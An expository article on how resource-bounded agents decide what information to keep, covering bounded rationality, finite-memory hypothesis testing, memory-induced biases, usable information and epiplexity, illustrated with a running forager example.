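# How resource-bounded agents select which summaries of the world to keep

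## Background: finite agents, summaries and budgets

A resource-bounded agent is anything that chooses actions with finite memory, computation and capacity to take in information. Animals, people, robots and computer programs are all examples. The world usually has far more possible situations than the agent has internal states, so the agent has to treat many situations as the same. A summary is what the agent's internal state keeps about the world or about its own past. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how an agent with limited means should choose for some seventy years, and choosing what to keep is part of that problem.

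### Why situations have to share a state

The plainest version of the argument comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define a bounded agent by a finite set of states, a starting state, a policy that picks an action given the current state, and an update rule

$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

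which computes the new state from the previous state, the last action and the newest observation. "State" covers everything inside the agent, including the weights of a neural network and any stored records. The agent never gets to reread its history. Whatever the update rule dropped is gone, unless the world shows it again.

If an agent has two actions and two possible observations, the number of possible histories quadruples at every time step, reaching 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 after ten steps. An agent with 1,000 states then has, on average, more than a thousand histories per state, whatever its update rule. Adding only twenty bits of storage multiplies the number of states by about a million, enough to offset ten more steps of growth. For any fixed amount of storage, though, the average number of histories per state keeps growing with each step.

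Another argument starts from the fact that the agent is part of the world. An exact model of the world would have to contain an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, puts it this way: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues formalize the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). They treat the agent as an automaton running inside a finite part of an unbounded computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, and prove that the size of its internal state space constrains it however big the agent is.

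*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* points out that a map smaller than its territory must leave something out unless the territory has some symmetry that allows a perfect compressed description. A checkerboard of a million squares can be described in one line of text, but the streets of New York, atom by atom, cannot. The essay also uses a street map to show that omission can be harmless. The map lacks potholes, power lines and building facades, but it still gives reliable answers about distance. So an agent has to discard detail, but it may not have to lose anything it cares about. Whether it does depends on which situations it merges, and counting alone does not determine that.

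### Memory, computation and intake

An agent can run into any of three limits while the other two are slack.

An agent's memory limits what it can carry over from one moment to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) measure what there is to know by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify something. An agent that will face one of eight known arcade games has at most three bits to learn about which game it is in. If the agent controls a robot that may work in any physical setting, there are far too many bits to store, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the designer has to decide which ones the agent should keep.

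Computation limits what the agent can do with information it already has. In chess, both players can see the whole position and could record it on a scrap of paper, so neither observation nor memory is the obstacle. But the economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, estimated that sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, too many for any player to work through.

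A limit on intake restricts how much information reaches the agent from the world. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) separates intake from memory in its notation, with one component for the signals the agent receives and another for its internal states. In people, this limit is called attention. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, mention consumers who don't become more frugal as their bank balance drops, although they could check it for free.

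The limits also trade off against each other. For example, a forager that can look again has less need to remember. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restricts the information in an agent's state to keep computation down, since no agent can go through its entire history within one time step. Other researchers have limited storage, energy, or the range of functions a network can express. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such explicit limits can be ad hoc, and that information capacity is hard to measure outside simple cases. The objection is strongest for experiments on large networks, since researchers can count the states and bits exactly in a problem with only a few situations.

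### A forager with three facts to track

Here is such a problem. Food lies to the left or to the right with even odds. Rain is present or absent, also with even odds. A predator is near with probability 0.1. The three facts are independent, so learning one does not change the odds of another. The forager can search on the left, search on the right, or hide, with these payoffs:

| Action | No predator near | Predator near |
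|---|---|---|
| Forage on the side with food | 4 | −46 |
| Forage on the wrong side | 1 | −49 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 |

There are eight possible situations. Each of the four without a predator has probability 0.225, and each of the four with one has probability 0.025.

A forager that knows everything takes the food when it is safe and hides otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. If the forager knows only the odds, it does best to hide, for a payoff of 0, because picking a side blindly has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −2.5. A summary can therefore be worth between 0 and 3.6 to this forager.

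The basic terms are easiest to state with the example at hand.

- Summary: what the agent's internal state keeps about the world or its own history; formally, a map from many situations to fewer internal states. A forager that remembers only whether it is raining has a summary with two states.
- Encoder: the rule, possibly random, that assigns each situation to an internal state. "Rain, state 1; no rain, state 2" is an encoder, and a forager that misreads the sky one time in ten has a random one.
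- Partition: the grouping of situations that a non-random encoder produces. The agent cannot tell situations in one group apart when it acts. The rain encoder makes two groups of four, and splitting either group gives a refinement of that partition.
- Budget: the limit on what the agent can use, in internal states, bits or steps of computation. A budget of two states allows the forager a single yes-or-no distinction.
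- Utility function: a numerical score of outcomes that represents what the agent wants. The table above is the forager's.
- Decision loss: the expected utility an agent gives up by acting on a summary instead of the full situation. A forager with only one internal state loses 3.6 − 0 = 3.6.
- Mutual information: the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The rain summary reveals one bit about the forager's situation.

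Two of these need formulas. Write $X$ for the situation, $M$ for the internal state, $a$ for an action and $U$ for utility. An agent in state $m$ can do no better than choose the action with the highest expected utility given $m$, so the decision loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(X,a)\big] - \sum_m P(m)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(X,a)\mid M=m\big].$$

Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from knowing the state:

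$$I(X;M) = H(X) - H(X\mid M), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x).$$

For the forager, food and rain contribute one bit of uncertainty each and the predator about 0.47, because a rare event is less uncertain than a coin toss. Knowing whether it is raining reduces the total from 2.47 bits to 1.47, which is the one bit in the list, but it doesn't improve the decision. Rain is unrelated to the payoffs and to the other two facts, so foraging without knowing those facts still averages −2.5 in either weather, the forager still hides, and the loss is still 3.6. Splitting the eight situations by rain is one of 127 ways to divide them into two groups.

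The same definitions apply to present-day software. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies language-model agents that answer questions after long conversations. Its encoder assigns each conversation history to one of $K$ memory states, and the loss is the value of the best answer given the full history minus the value of the answer the agent gives from its memory state. The paper differs from the earlier definitions in two ways. Only access to the past counts against the budget, not access to the current question, and the central results use the loss on the worst history instead of the average. By this measure, a forager that always hides loses 4, the value it misses whenever no predator is near.

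### Bounded rationality and what it tells an agent to optimise

Classical decision theory tells an agent to weight the utility of each action's possible outcomes by their probabilities and choose the action with the highest total. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, remark that nobody intended this theory to be implemented. Taken literally, it requires unlimited time and computing power. Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when these are limited.

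Simon (1955) began by attacking the idea of "economic man", who has clear knowledge of the alternatives, stable preferences and the skill to compute the best option. He found no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. (The phrase "bounded rationality" is not in the 1955 paper. According to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the article, it first appeared in 1957.) Simon proposed that people instead choose an option that is good enough. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches that amount. The threshold is called the aspiration level, and the rule is called satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". In an earlier draft, Simon (1953) let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce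 the number of possibilities to examine. Simon estimated 10²⁴ variations for chess, but by looking only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he cut this to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried.

Simon also allowed that an organism may deliberately simplify its model of a situation to fit its computing capacity. Such a simplified model is a summary. Satisficing gives the agent a rule for when to stop searching, but little guidance on which simplification to adopt.

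In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, offered a sharper standard. They first dismissed some rivals. A program that eventually finds the right chess move may do so 10⁵⁰ times too late. The statistician I. J. Good had suggested maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included, but finding the ideal course of deliberation for each decision also takes computation, often more than the decision itself. Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise over programs. Fix a machine $M$, the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs it can run, and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The bounded-optimal program is

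$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs program $l$. Suppose the machine has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. With a known deadline at 6 seconds, the best program runs the five-second procedure and ignores the better one that would finish late.

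Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run, but that program may be hard to identify. Russell and Subramanian note that some chess program must be the best for a computer with eight megabytes of memory, and admit that they do not yet know which one.

Resource-rational analysis applies the same thinking to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic $h$ for a given brain and situation as the one that maximises

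$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}],$$

where the cost covers the time and mental resources that the heuristic takes away from other decisions. Satisficing can come out of this formula as a special case. Suppose the forager knows that no predator is near and examines one side at a time, at cost $c$ per look. With an aspiration level of 1 it accepts whatever it finds first and averages 2.5, less one look. With a level of 4 it goes on to the other side whenever the first pays only 1, so it always ends up with 4 and takes a second look half the time. The higher level is better whenever $c$ is below 3.

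It is unclear how closely people follow such rules. Lieder and Griffiths cite work on perceptual judgments in which people gathered more evidence than the reward-maximising rule required. They present their approach as a method for building models, not as an established theory of the mind. Researchers using the method can revise the assumed costs when a prediction fails, so a good fit is weak evidence unless those costs are measured separately.

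### Who selects the summary

None of these standards requires the agent itself to do the optimising. Some selection happens while the agent acts. Simon's chess player looks more closely at the lines where a win seems possible and leaves the rest vague, and choosing where to look draws on the same budget as the decision. Selection also happens more slowly through learning, as experience changes the encoder over many decisions. A designer, or evolution, fixes much of the selection before the agent does anything. Lu and colleagues describe a simplified version of DQN, a neural-network agent for arcade games, in which the agent represents its current situation by the last few screen images. The designer chooses how many images to keep. The agent drops the oldest one at every step, whatever it shows, while training adjusts the network weights that hold what the agent has learned about the game.

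The memory system in *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* combines all of these. Its designers set the number of memory states, accumulated data determines when a state should split, and the agent assigns a conversation to a state only when a question arrives.

An agent can have a good summary without ever having compared it with another, which removes an apparent regress. If an agent had to compute its best summary before every action, the computation would use up the resources that the summary was meant to save. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never have to solve the optimisation problem in the moment, because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it for them. Russell and Subramanian likewise treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program need not represent it.

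Evolution and learning also work with limited experience, so Lieder and Griffiths do not expect them to produce perfect results. The results suit the conditions that shaped them. For example, a forager that inherits its encoder from ancestors who lived among predators will keep watching for predators on an island that has none.

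## What limited memory forces an agent to discard

In the model of Abel and colleagues, if two histories leave an agent in the same state, its state will remain the same in both cases as long as the same events follow. Suppose a forager records only whether it is raining. After a wet Friday, its behavior cannot depend on whether a predator passed on Monday, unless the predator left a trace that the forager can still find.

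Updating step by step also makes some summaries take more memory than they appear to need. The question "Was it raining yesterday?" has two answers, but an agent that must answer it every day needs four states, because it must also remember today's weather to answer tomorrow. Abel and colleagues note that, for this kind of reason, step-by-step updates can produce only some of the possible maps from histories to states.

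### Telling two coins apart

For one simple problem, we know exactly how much accuracy an agent loses by having few states. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) consider an agent that watches an endless series of independent observations and has to decide which of two hypotheses about them is true. For example, the observations might be tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, with each value equally likely at the start. The agent has $m$ states, a fixed update rule that may involve chance, and a fixed guess for each state.

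With unlimited memory the agent could keep count of the heads, and its error would shrink to zero. To find the limit for $m$ states, divide the probability of each observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. This is the observation's likelihood ratio. Let $\gamma$ be the largest such ratio divided by the smallest. With equal priors, the lowest long-run probability of error is

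$$P^* = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

Heads has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and tails has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, so $\gamma$ = 2.25 and the error is $1/(1+1.5^{\,m-1})$, where $m$ is the number of memory states. The error is 0.40 with two states, 0.165 with five and 0.025 with ten, and more tosses do not reduce it.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), explains where the limit comes from. The ratio between the share of time the agent spends in a state under one coin and the share under the other measures how much evidence that state gives about the coin. If the states are ordered by this ratio, it can grow by a factor of at most $\gamma$ from one state to the next, because no single observation separates the hypotheses better than that. From the first state to the last, it can therefore grow by a factor of at most $\gamma^{m-1}$.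 Splitting that range evenly between the coins leaves odds of $1.5^{\,m-1}$ to one at each end. For five states, these odds are about 5 to 1, the same as after four heads in a row.

The forager example shows how utility affects whether a small memory is useful. Suppose a predator has settled nearby with probability 0.1, and twigs snap on 60% of mornings if it has and on 40% if it has not. The forager can see where the food is, but twigs are its only evidence about the predator. If every mistake counted equally, a forager with two or three memory states would do best to ignore the twigs and assume there is no predator. Hellman and Cover's formula for unequal priors requires $\gamma^{m-1}$, where $m$ is the number of states and $\gamma$ is 2.25 here, to be at least as large as the prior odds of 9 to 1. With three states it is only about 5. But under the forager's payoffs, foraging beside a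 predator yields 46 less than hiding, while hiding when there is no predator yields 4 less than foraging. Weighting the priors by these losses brings the odds close to even, so even two states help. The best two-state memory lowers the decision loss from 3.6 to about 3.2. Five states lower it to 1.3 and ten to 0.2.

### Why the best memory ignores most of the evidence

A natural design for the coin problem is a counter that moves up a state on heads and down a state on tails, and stays in the top or bottom state when it can't go further. Hellman (1972) calculated its error rate in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*. For these coins, a ten-state counter is wrong 11.6% of the time, more than four times the minimum, because it spends too much time in the middle states, which carry little information.

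Hellman and Cover's remedy is to make the end states hard to leave. When a toss points away from an end state, the machine steps back only with a small probability $\delta$. Three states are enough to see the effect. Let the agent guess at random in the middle state, and let it start there:

| Chance $\delta$ of stepping back | Time in the middle state | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 0.368 |
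| 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.316 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.309 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.400 |

For every positive $\delta$, the machine spends 2.25 times as long in the correct end state as in the wrong one. Lowering $\delta$ keeps that ratio the same but reduces the time spent in the middle, so the error approaches the theoretical limit of 0.308 without reaching it. At $\delta = 0$, the error jumps to 0.4 because the first toss permanently decides the machine's answer. There is therefore no best machine here, since a smaller positive $\delta$ always brings the error closer to the limit.

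When there are more than two kinds of observation, the near-optimal machine also ignores all but the most informative ones. Suppose the forager finds fresh tracks on 2% of mornings if the predator is near and 0.2% if it is not, and sees deer grazing calmly on 0.2% of mornings if the predator is near and 2% if it is not. This makes $\gamma$ 100. A forager with two states that switches to "near" on tracks and to "absent" on deer is wrong one time in eleven, which is the minimum for two states when both hypotheses are equally likely. It ignores what happens on about 98% of mornings. If it also switched whenever a twig snapped or failed to snap, it would be wrong 39% of the time, because the weaker evidence from twigs would overwrite the stronger evidence from tracks and deer.

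Berg and colleagues contrast waiting for rare events with keeping the obvious statistics. An agent that counts both tosses and heads uses up ten states after three tosses, and the majority of three tosses points to the wrong coin 35% of the time.

### Time, clocks and chance

Hellman and Cover's formula doesn't account for the time an agent spends waiting for evidence. The forager that relies on tracks and deer gets usable evidence about once in 45 mornings, which is too slow if it has only a month. Samaniego (1975), in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*, adapted the machine to a fixed number $n$ of observations and found that the optimal probability of leaving an end state shrinks in proportion to $(\ln n)/n$, so an agent with less time should leave an end state more readily.

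Memory and time can trade off much more steeply than in the coin problem. Berg and colleagues describe a result by Ran Raz about learning a hidden string of $d$ bits. Each example gives a random set of positions and whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A learner that stores every example as an equation needs about $d$ examples and on the order of $d^2$ bits of memory. Raz proved that a learner with less than $d^2/25$ bits needs at least $2^{d/25}$ examples. To learn a 1,000-bit string, a learner with less than 40,000 bits of memory would need over a trillion examples, even though storing the string takes only 1,000 bits.

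The formula also assumes that the update rule stays the same over time. Thomas Cover had earlier found a four-state machine whose error on the coin problem goes to zero. It stores its current guess and whether the present run of heads or tails is still unbroken, and it changes the guess only after increasingly long runs. An outside clock sets the required run length, and by the millionth toss that clock needs about twenty bits of memory. Berg and colleagues exclude such machines because their state count leaves out the clock's memory.

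Counting an agent's states leaves out another resource, randomness. Abel and colleagues' bounded agent updates deterministically, so it cannot decide at random whether to leave an end state. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) showed that for any number of states there are problems on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. Hellman (1972) showed that for any given problem, a deterministic machine can match the best randomised one with a fixed number of extra bits, however large the memory already is. The two results are compatible because the number of extra bits depends on the problem. For a fixed problem and a large memory, the extra bits are a negligible fraction of the total.

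Limits like these can hold even when the tosses are not independent and the coin changes. In *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026) let an adversary see the machine's past states before choosing the distribution of each observation from a set that belongs to the true hypothesis. They found the lowest guaranteed error to within one memory state. For a coin whose chance of heads varies between 0.6 and 0.8 under one hypothesis and between 0.2 and 0.4 under the other, that error is exactly $1/(1+1.5^{\,m-1})$, the same as before. The true hypothesis still has to stay fixed.

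### How a good memory comes to look biased

*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, by the economist Andrea Wilson (2014), shows that someone making the best use of a small memory would behave much like a person who reaches a firm view early and then disregards contrary evidence, even though that behavior seems like bad reasoning. A 2003 working paper of the same title sets out the simplest case in detail.

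In this model, the world is in one of two conditions, high or low, with equal probability. The decision maker receives a series of signals, each correct with probability $\rho$ greater than one half. Before each signal, the series ends with small probability $\eta$, and the decision maker must then decide. The decision maker has $N$ memory states and cannot tell how much time has passed. The decision maker gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

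Wilson finds that for small $\eta$, the best rule is essentially Hellman and Cover's machine. The decision maker starts in the middle, moves one state up or down with each signal, and almost never leaves an end state. With $\rho$ = 0.6 and five states, the error approaches the same 0.165. Never leaving the end states would raise it to 0.308. The top state corresponds to 83.5% confidence, which is what a person with perfect memory would have after four high signals and no low ones. Wilson's decision maker almost stops responding to evidence at that level because five states cannot support a stronger belief, whereas someone with perfect memory stops only when practically certain.

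The order of the signals therefore affects what this person believes. If two high signals come before four low ones, the high signals lead to the top state, where the low signals will most likely have no effect, so the person ends up 83.5% confident in "high". If the four low signals come first, the person most likely ends up 83.5% confident in "low". With perfect memory, the probability of "high" would be 31% in either order. Wilson proves that early signals get too much weight in short series. In very long series, the most recent signals get too much weight, because the decision maker has by then left the end states many times and the starting point no longer matters.

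The same evidence can also make two people disagree more. Wilson imagines two people with four memory states each, one starting in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive a low signal and then two high ones. The person in state 2 drops to state 1 and probably stays there. The other drops to state 2, then climbs to state 4. With $\rho$ = 0.6, the first person's probability for "high" falls from 40% to 23% and the second's rises from 60% to 77%, although the evidence as a whole slightly favours "high". Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment from 151 students and gave them all the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it does, and the opponents more convinced that it does not.

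The match is suggestive, but the experiment did not vary how much the students could remember, so it cannot show that limited memory was the cause. The model also depends on the truth staying fixed, the decision maker expecting a long series of signals, and the series having a constant chance of ending. This constant chance makes all periods look alike, so the decision maker never has a reason to depart from the rule. With a known deadline, the memory state could indicate roughly how much time is left, and a rule that was best at the outset might no longer be worth following.

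### When it pays to keep updating

A memory that changes slowly does badly if the truth changes. Suppose someone swaps the two coins every hundred tosses. After a swap, the three-state machine with $\delta$ = 0.01 takes nearly 280 tosses on average to get from the wrong end state to the right one, so its guesses are no better than chance. The plain counter makes the same change in four or five tosses and is wrong about 37% of the time.

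An agent with limited memory may have to keep revising what it remembers even if the world never changes. For example, a forager might spend a hundred days in one of a thousand predator-free valleys, then move to another at random. Each valley always has food on the same side, the left in half of them and the right in the other half. With a thousand bits, the forager could record the correct side for every valley, never revise the record again, and earn 4 a day. With one bit, it can do almost as well by remembering where it last found food, updating the bit when it reaches a valley with food on the other side. It then risks a mistake only on its first day in each valley and averages 3.985. If it always chose the same side, it would average 2.5.

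Lewandowski and colleagues trace this idea to the big world hypothesis, which they credit to a 2024 paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. The world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. It should then keep adjusting an approximate solution to suit its recent experience, which researchers call tracking. An agent that keeps tracking can still converge by Abel and colleagues' definition, which is met once the smallest number of states that could produce the agent's future behaviour stops falling. The one-bit forager meets that definition from the start because it will always need two states, even though it will keep switching between them.

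To test whether learning methods can keep learning indefinitely, Lewandowski and colleagues built a task in 2025 that measures what they call interactivity. The agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is how much continuing to learn reduces its prediction error, compared with a copy that stops learning. To score well, it must keep finding experience that is new but learnable. Deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, had trouble sustaining their scores. Deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps between layers, sustained higher scores as they got bigger. These results are evidence that standard networks are poor at learning indefinitely, but they are weaker evidence for the big world hypothesis, because the task is defined so that an agent that stops learning scores zero.

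Computers keep growing, so for a fixed problem any limit on memory is largely temporary. Going from ten states to twenty takes one extra bit and cuts the error in the coin problem from 0.025 to less than 0.0005, and any phone could store the side for each of a thousand valleys. But Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent with more hardware is still only a part of its world. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that the agent has to divide this capacity between behaving in more complex ways and predicting its behaviour better.

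The proof does not establish how much a large agent loses in practice. An agent whose decisions depend on only a few stable facts could learn them and then stop learning. The hypothesis is more plausible where the relevant part of the world grows along with the agent. For instance, a trading program that gets a bigger computer competes with other programs whose owners can also buy bigger computers.

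## What limited computation adds to the problem

An agent can store exactly the right bits and still be unable to use them. Consider the forager that moves at random among predator-free valleys, each with food always on the same side. It now has a million valleys instead of a thousand and spends only one day in each, so remembering where it last found food no longer helps. A full record of the sides takes a million bits, but suppose a short program could generate them all from a 128-bit number, the seed. A forager that has the seed and can run the program in time earns 4 every day, while one that has the seed but can't run the program in time has to guess and averages 2.5.

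### A good summary for one agent and a worthless one for another

Such a program is a pseudorandom generator. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. A function $G$ that stretches $k$ bits into $n$ bits is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test $D$ whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$,

$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\big| < \text{negl}(k).$$

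Here $s$ is a random seed, $u$ is a string of $n$ truly random bits, and $\text{negl}(k)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $k$. The numerical library JAX, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A forager could encrypt a valley's number the same way to get the side for that valley without computing the others.

Under an equivalent definition, no fast predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. A forager that has recorded 999,999 valleys but does not know the seed therefore still averages 2.5 in the last one. In principle its record identifies the seed, since only 2¹²⁸ of the 2^1,000,000 possible records can come from the generator, but trying every seed at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

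Mutual information is the same for all these foragers, because the seed reveals 128 bits about the valleys whoever holds it. The formula for decision loss misses the difference too, since it lets an agent choose the best action given its internal state however long that takes to work out. To count computation, let $\Pi$ be the set of decision rules that the agent can run in time, and write

$$L_\Pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(X,a)\big]-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}\big[U(X,\pi(M))\big],$$

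where the internal state $M$ now includes the number of the current valley. If $\Pi$ contains every possible rule, this is the old decision loss, and holding the seed brings it to zero. For a forager that cannot run the generator, the loss is 1.5 a day with or without the seed.

### The assumption after October 2026

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but no function in use has been proved one-way, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022). The article reports a theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that connects the question to summaries. One-way functions exist exactly when a version of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, is hard to compute in a specific sense. If fast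 programs could reliably compute how briefly data can be described, pseudorandom generators would not exist.

A related assumption fell in October 2026. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of $n$ yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions on up to three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving it takes time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

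$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$ but faster than $n^c$ for any $c < 1$. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a 1990 hypothesis, which is still plausible and rules out only running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to every computation that guesses an answer and then checks it, such as guessing a seed and checking it against the recorded valleys. The result therefore rules out the most optimistic security claims, which say that an attack needs time $2^{\varepsilon k}$, at least for generators so fast that checking a seed takes time proportional to its length. The definition of a pseudorandom generator only requires attacks to take longer than every power of $k$, and the new running times are still far longer than that.

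The new algorithms are no practical threat to a 128-bit seed either. Expressing the search for a seed as a 3-SAT problem requires variables for the generator's intermediate steps, which can easily number in the thousands. The algorithms also save computation only on extremely large problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) cites Szeider's analysis of OpenAI's algorithm, which has "exhaustive search below 2^131071" in its title.

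A particular cipher is more likely to be broken than the general assumption is to be false. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected. If a weakness like this let a forager recover the seed, valleys that had looked random would become predictable, although nothing about them had changed.

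### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the measure of information. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the agent can use. Each rule $f$ takes an observation $x$, or no observation (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for each possible value of $y$. The agent's uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of its rules achieves:

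$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](y)\big].$$

The usable information from $X$ to $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers it:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

Usable information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the observation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every rule, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with a fixed spread, usable information is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains.

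Suppose the forager can look for two independent signs, each present half the time, and food is on the left exactly when both signs are present or both are absent. Together the signs give one bit of information about where the food is. If each of the forager's rules can use only one sign, the usable information is zero, because either sign alone leaves the odds even. If the forager instead compares the signs on the way and stores "same" or "different", the stored word carries one usable bit, and the payoff on a predator-free day rises from 2.5 to 4.

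Mutual information was one bit throughout. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that computing on an observation can never raise its mutual information with anything else:

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)\quad\text{for any function } t.$$

Comparing the signs is consistent with this, because it added no facts about the food. It performed a computation that the forager's prediction rules could not. If the family $\mathcal{V}$ had already contained every rule of the form "compare the signs, then predict", the comparison would not have increased usable information. The increase therefore requires some computation that an agent can do before the decision but not while deciding.

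Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could derive the text from the encrypted version or the reverse, so both have the same mutual information with whatever a reader wants to predict. But a reader with limited computation can use only the text, so decrypting the message creates usable information. Usable information is also asymmetric. For a forager that can run the generator, the seed has a great deal of usable information about the valleys, but the valleys have almost none about the seed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same point to neural networks, noting that one part of a network may encode a fact in such a tangled form that a simpler model can make little use of it.

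Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions. Usable information is easier to estimate when the family of predictors is restricted enough. Xu and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. But the amount of usable information depends on which family the researcher chooses.

### Telling structure from noise

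Usable information also requires someone to choose the target $Y$. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much an observer with limited time can learn from data before anyone has chosen a task. Finzi and colleagues consider programs $P$ that can both generate data and calculate the probability of any given data within $T$ steps. They select

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}.$$

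This is a two-part code. The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data using the program's probabilities. The length of the best program, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, and the second term for that program, $H_T(X)$, is the time-bounded entropy. Information counts as structure if including it in the program saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first, and otherwise it counts as noise.

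Suppose a forager has 1,000 days of records from a place where food is on the left 90% of the time. Listing the sides takes 1,000 bits. A program of, say, 60 bits that includes the 90% figure cuts the remaining description to 469 bits, for a total of 529. A further rule that takes 300 bits to state and saves only 200 would increase the total, so the best program leaves it out and it counts as noise. Over 10,000 days, the same rule would save 2,000 bits and count as structure. But a rule that takes more than $T$ steps to run counts as noise no matter how many bits it would save.

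Repetitive data have low epiplexity because a short program describes them, and coin tosses have low epiplexity because a longer program would not predict them any better. Pseudorandom output resembles coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to observers limited to polynomial time, $n$ bits of a pseudorandom generator's output contain nearly $n$ bits of noise and almost no structure, although the seed has only $k$ bits. The million valleys therefore look like a million bits of noise to such observers. The calculation averages over all seeds, so no single program can contain the right seed. A forager that already knows the seed can describe all the valleys with 128 bits and a short program.

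Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate how many bits of structure the weights store. Their quick estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. A more rigorous method encodes how a student network learns from a teacher network. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

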